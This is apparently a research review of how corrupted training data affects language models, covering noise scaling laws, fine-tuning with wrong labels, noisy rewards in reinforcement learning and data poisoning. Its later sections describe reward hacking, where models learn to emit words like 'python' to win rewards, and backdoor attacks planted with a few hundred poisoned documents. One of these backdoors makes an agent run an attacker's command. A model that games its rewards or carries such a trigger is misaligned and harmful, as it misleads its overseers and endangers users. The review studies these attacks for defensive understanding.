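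The derivation also makes training time depend on η, since with less corruption the model must train longer for the two effects to balance. The experiments, however, compared different values of η at the same training time. In that case the theory reduces to a term in η plus a term in η², and the slope on a log-log plot lies between 1 and 2 when both terms are positive. Halder and colleagues reconcile the theory with the experiments by assuming that their runs lasted about as long as the balance requires. They call the connection to language models an open question and say that low corruption rates need more experiments.

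### How much extra data makes up for corruption

A developer with a noisy dataset may be able to collect more text instead of cleaning what is there. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, extended a standard formula for pretraining loss to cover this choice:

loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and Q the quality of the data, here 1 − η. E is the loss that remains with unlimited data and parameters. (The β and γ in this formula have nothing to do with the exponents of training time above.)

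Researchers ran 63 experiments on English–German translation, with up to 2 million sentence pairs, and 63 on next-token prediction, with 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens from C4. For each task, they tested three dataset sizes at seven corruption levels from 0 to 50%, and ran each combination three times. They replaced half the tokens in each corrupted sample, using blanks for translation and random tokens for next-token prediction. A stated corruption level of 50% therefore meant that about a quarter of all tokens were replaced.

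| Task | β | γ | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 |

To keep the loss the same when quality drops from 1 to Q, D^β Q^γ must stay constant, so the dataset size D must grow by a factor of Q^(−γ/β).

| Corrupted samples | Data needed, translation | Data needed, next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 times | 1.11 times |
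| 20% | 1.17 times | 1.25 times |
| 30% | 1.28 times | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 1.62 times | 2.02 times |

For next-token prediction, increasing the dataset by these factors restores the number of clean samples almost exactly, so under the fitted law a corrupted sample neither helps nor hurts. In translation, each corrupted pair is worth about a quarter of a clean one at 50% corruption. A sentence with half its words blanked out still shows which of the remaining words go together.

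In Subramanyam and colleagues' formula, the useful amount of data falls like Q^(γ/β). In theory, it should fall like Q for some kinds of noise and like Q² for random label flips. They take γ being below 1 as a sign of unexpected robustness, but the exponent to compare with theory is γ/β. By that measure, next-token prediction is about as sensitive as theory predicts for the noise that follows Q, and only translation is clearly more robust.

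The law also fits less well for the largest dataset. The table compares average measured losses for next-token prediction with the values the fitted law gives.

| Training tokens | Clean loss | Rise at 10% corruption | Rise at 50% corruption | Rise at 50% under the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 0.058 | 0.298 | 0.310 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 0.017 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 0.009 | 0.087 | 0.050 |

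With 10 billion tokens, half-corrupted data did about 75% more damage than predicted. Interpolation between the clean runs shows that training on those 10 billion tokens was only about as effective as training on 3 billion clean ones, although 5 billion came from untouched samples. At this scale the corrupted text evidently did some harm itself, and offsetting the corruption would take roughly three times as much data instead of twice as much.

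The curve also got steeper with longer training, as it did in Halder and colleagues' larger models. Raising corruption from 10% to 50% multiplied the damage by about 5 in the smallest dataset, 8 in the middle one and 10 in the largest. The quality-aware law is linear in η when η is small, so it cannot describe a changing exponent.

Each task used a single model size, so the experiments do not show whether cleaner data can replace a larger model. The fitted γ depended on how well training was tuned. It was about 0.39 at sensible step sizes, 0.18 when training was unstable and 0.04 when the model was badly undertrained.

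### Wrong answers and misspelled questions in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning examples pair an input with a target answer, and errors in the answer do far more harm than errors in the input. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three kinds of noise in GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). Label noise reversed the label on a review, or replaced the right answer or translation with one from another example. Typing noise changed single characters in about 10% of the input words, and grammatical noise introduced mistakes such as "a apple" in about 15%. The test data stayed clean.

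The scores below are accuracy for judging whether reviews are positive, F1 (word overlap with the right answer) for answering questions about a passage, and BLEU (similarity to a reference translation) for English–French translation.

| Task | Model | Clean | Labels, 20% | Labels, 30% | Labels, 40% | Typing, 40% | Grammar, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
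| Reviews | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
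| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong labels hurt performance most on the review task, especially as their share rose from 30% to 40%. The task has only two possible verdicts, so when 40% of labels are flipped, the correct verdict has only a narrow majority. In translation, the two larger models lost little performance even at 40%. The wrong translations were unrelated to the source sentence and to each other, so they did not support any particular wrong answer, much like random labels spread over many classes.

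Typing and grammatical errors made almost no difference, and some scores rose slightly. However, the amounts of corruption were not equal. At 40% typing noise, only about 4% of all input words contained an error, and every target answer was still correct.

Individual scores in the table are not very reliable. Llama-2's score on questions fell to 52.2 at 30% wrong labels but was 73.9 at 40%, and GPT-2 apparently gained eight points from typing errors. The experiments repeated training with other random seeds for only one of these settings, Llama-2 on reviews with 40% wrong labels. The method of fine-tuning does not seem to explain the differences between models. Fine-tuning updated all of GPT-2's parameters but only small add-on modules in the other two models. When GPT-2 was fine-tuned with such modules, it scored 73.9% on reviews at 40% wrong labels, close to the 75.5% in the table.

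### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

Developers can train a language model in mathematics or programming on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above the group's average. Checkers sometimes reward wrong answers (false positives) and reject right ones (false negatives).

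Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. If the errors are random, a right answer earns the reward with probability 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns it with probability equal to the false positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate,

and it scales the signal that the model learns from. If a share η of all rewards flips at random, J is 1 − 2η, the same factor by which random label flips shrink the differences between classifiers. With 40% flips, the checker rewards 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J is 0.2. The model should learn more slowly when J is positive, learn nothing when it is zero, and get worse when it is negative.

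Real checkers can lose a substantial part of the signal. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.9. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.5.

Experiments that vary the share of wrong rewards only partly agree with the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for a chosen share of the questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

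How the errors are distributed across groups of answers also matters. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole groups in up to 15% of cases, the result stayed within two points of the clean one. Flipping only 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that when all eight answers in a group are right, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Flipping all eight rewards leaves them equal, but flipping one makes a correct answer look like the only failure, and training strongly discourages that answer.

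False positives can do more damage than false negatives even when J is the same. In a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, the final score was 20.8 with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. In tests by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those tests left out a common safeguard that limits the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about six points in a short check.

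Errors that the model can learn to trigger harm training far more than random ones. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rewarded correct answers to arithmetic problems, but also any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because writing that word was easier than solving the problem. With a similar flaw that rewarded answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. When a flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

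The share of wrong rewards at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. A flaw that affects very few of the model's first answers can affect nearly all of its later ones, because training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a language model acting as the checker tended to approve answers that merely began as if they were going to reason. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Unlike in the fixed datasets of the earlier sections, the corrupted fraction here depends on what the model has learned.

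### The dispute over random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math models became much more accurate on mathematics problems after training with random or even incorrect rewards. The result for random rewards was unexpected because their J is zero, so the model should learn nothing from them.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment and finds large gains on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The gains were marginal for a version of that model already trained to follow instructions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. The paper attributes the result to the prompt format and to test problems that the Qwen model had probably seen in pretraining. Before random-reward training, putting the questions into the official chat format sharply lowered the Qwen model's accuracy. The training then largely restored the accuracy the model had without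 that format.

Other papers look for the cause inside the training process. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation and argues that particular layers of the network cause the switch from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasises the limit on the size of each training update. Under random rewards, this limit mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. When outputs are less varied, the model is more confident, which may bring out abilities it already had.

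*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests how much the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model. When two versions of a model were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. In another test, the "problems" were sequences of random tokens, and training had very different effects depending on whether the prompt also included a standard instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper concludes that random rewards can make a skill easier to use if the model already has it and the prompt calls for it.

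These explanations can all be partly right, and none requires the rewards to contain information about correct answers. They make some flat degradation curves suspect. If a model can improve on a benchmark without useful rewards, high accuracy with 40% wrong rewards may reflect recall or better use of the answer format as well as resistance to noise. In the test by Lv and colleagues, the low starting score of 4.8% suggests that format played a part. But the model learned nothing when 50% of the rewards were flipped, so correct rewards also mattered. A fairer test would use new problems, several model families and a comparison run with purely random rewards.

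### Backdoors depend on counts more than shares

Perplexity and benchmark scores average over many ordinary inputs, so they can miss a backdoor, which affects only inputs that contain its trigger. An attacker does not need to outweigh the clean data to plant one.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

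The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one, so the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smaller model.

Clean text does little to dilute a backdoor, probably because it never contains the trigger and so gives the model no evidence against the planted association. With ordinary corruption, the training data also contains clean examples of the same thing, which counteract the corrupted ones.

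The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those of a model fine-tuned on clean data. In a separate pretraining test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The speed depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in.

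More complex behaviour may need far more than 250 documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could make a model run an attacker's command on a user's computer. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to become agents that operate a computer through typed commands. One trigger was everyday text that could appear in a user's request, and the other was a string that never appears in ordinary text. The table shows how often the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

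| Parameters | Everyday trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable, although all three were trained on the same amount of poisoned and clean text. Ordinary performance did not reveal the poisoning. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after poisoned pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

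Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poisoned data for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger. The success rate fell from 20.0% to 0.8% at a tenth of the original amount and 1.4% at 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data. Each of the two low figures comes from a single run, so the difference between them is probably chance. The backdoor was weak but still present, since the command never appeared without the trigger. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. However, ten times as many poisoned documents as in the gibberish attack were not enough for a reliable effect.

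The exponents for general damage explain why such small shares of corrupted data leave perplexity unchanged. Suppose 1% corruption raises perplexity by 1%. At 0.00016%, the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, perplexity would rise by about 0.01% if the exponent were 0.5 and by far less if it were 1. Either rise would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs.

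Some people are deliberately trying to cause general damage to language models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data. It is unknown how many have joined or whether the campaign has harmed any model.
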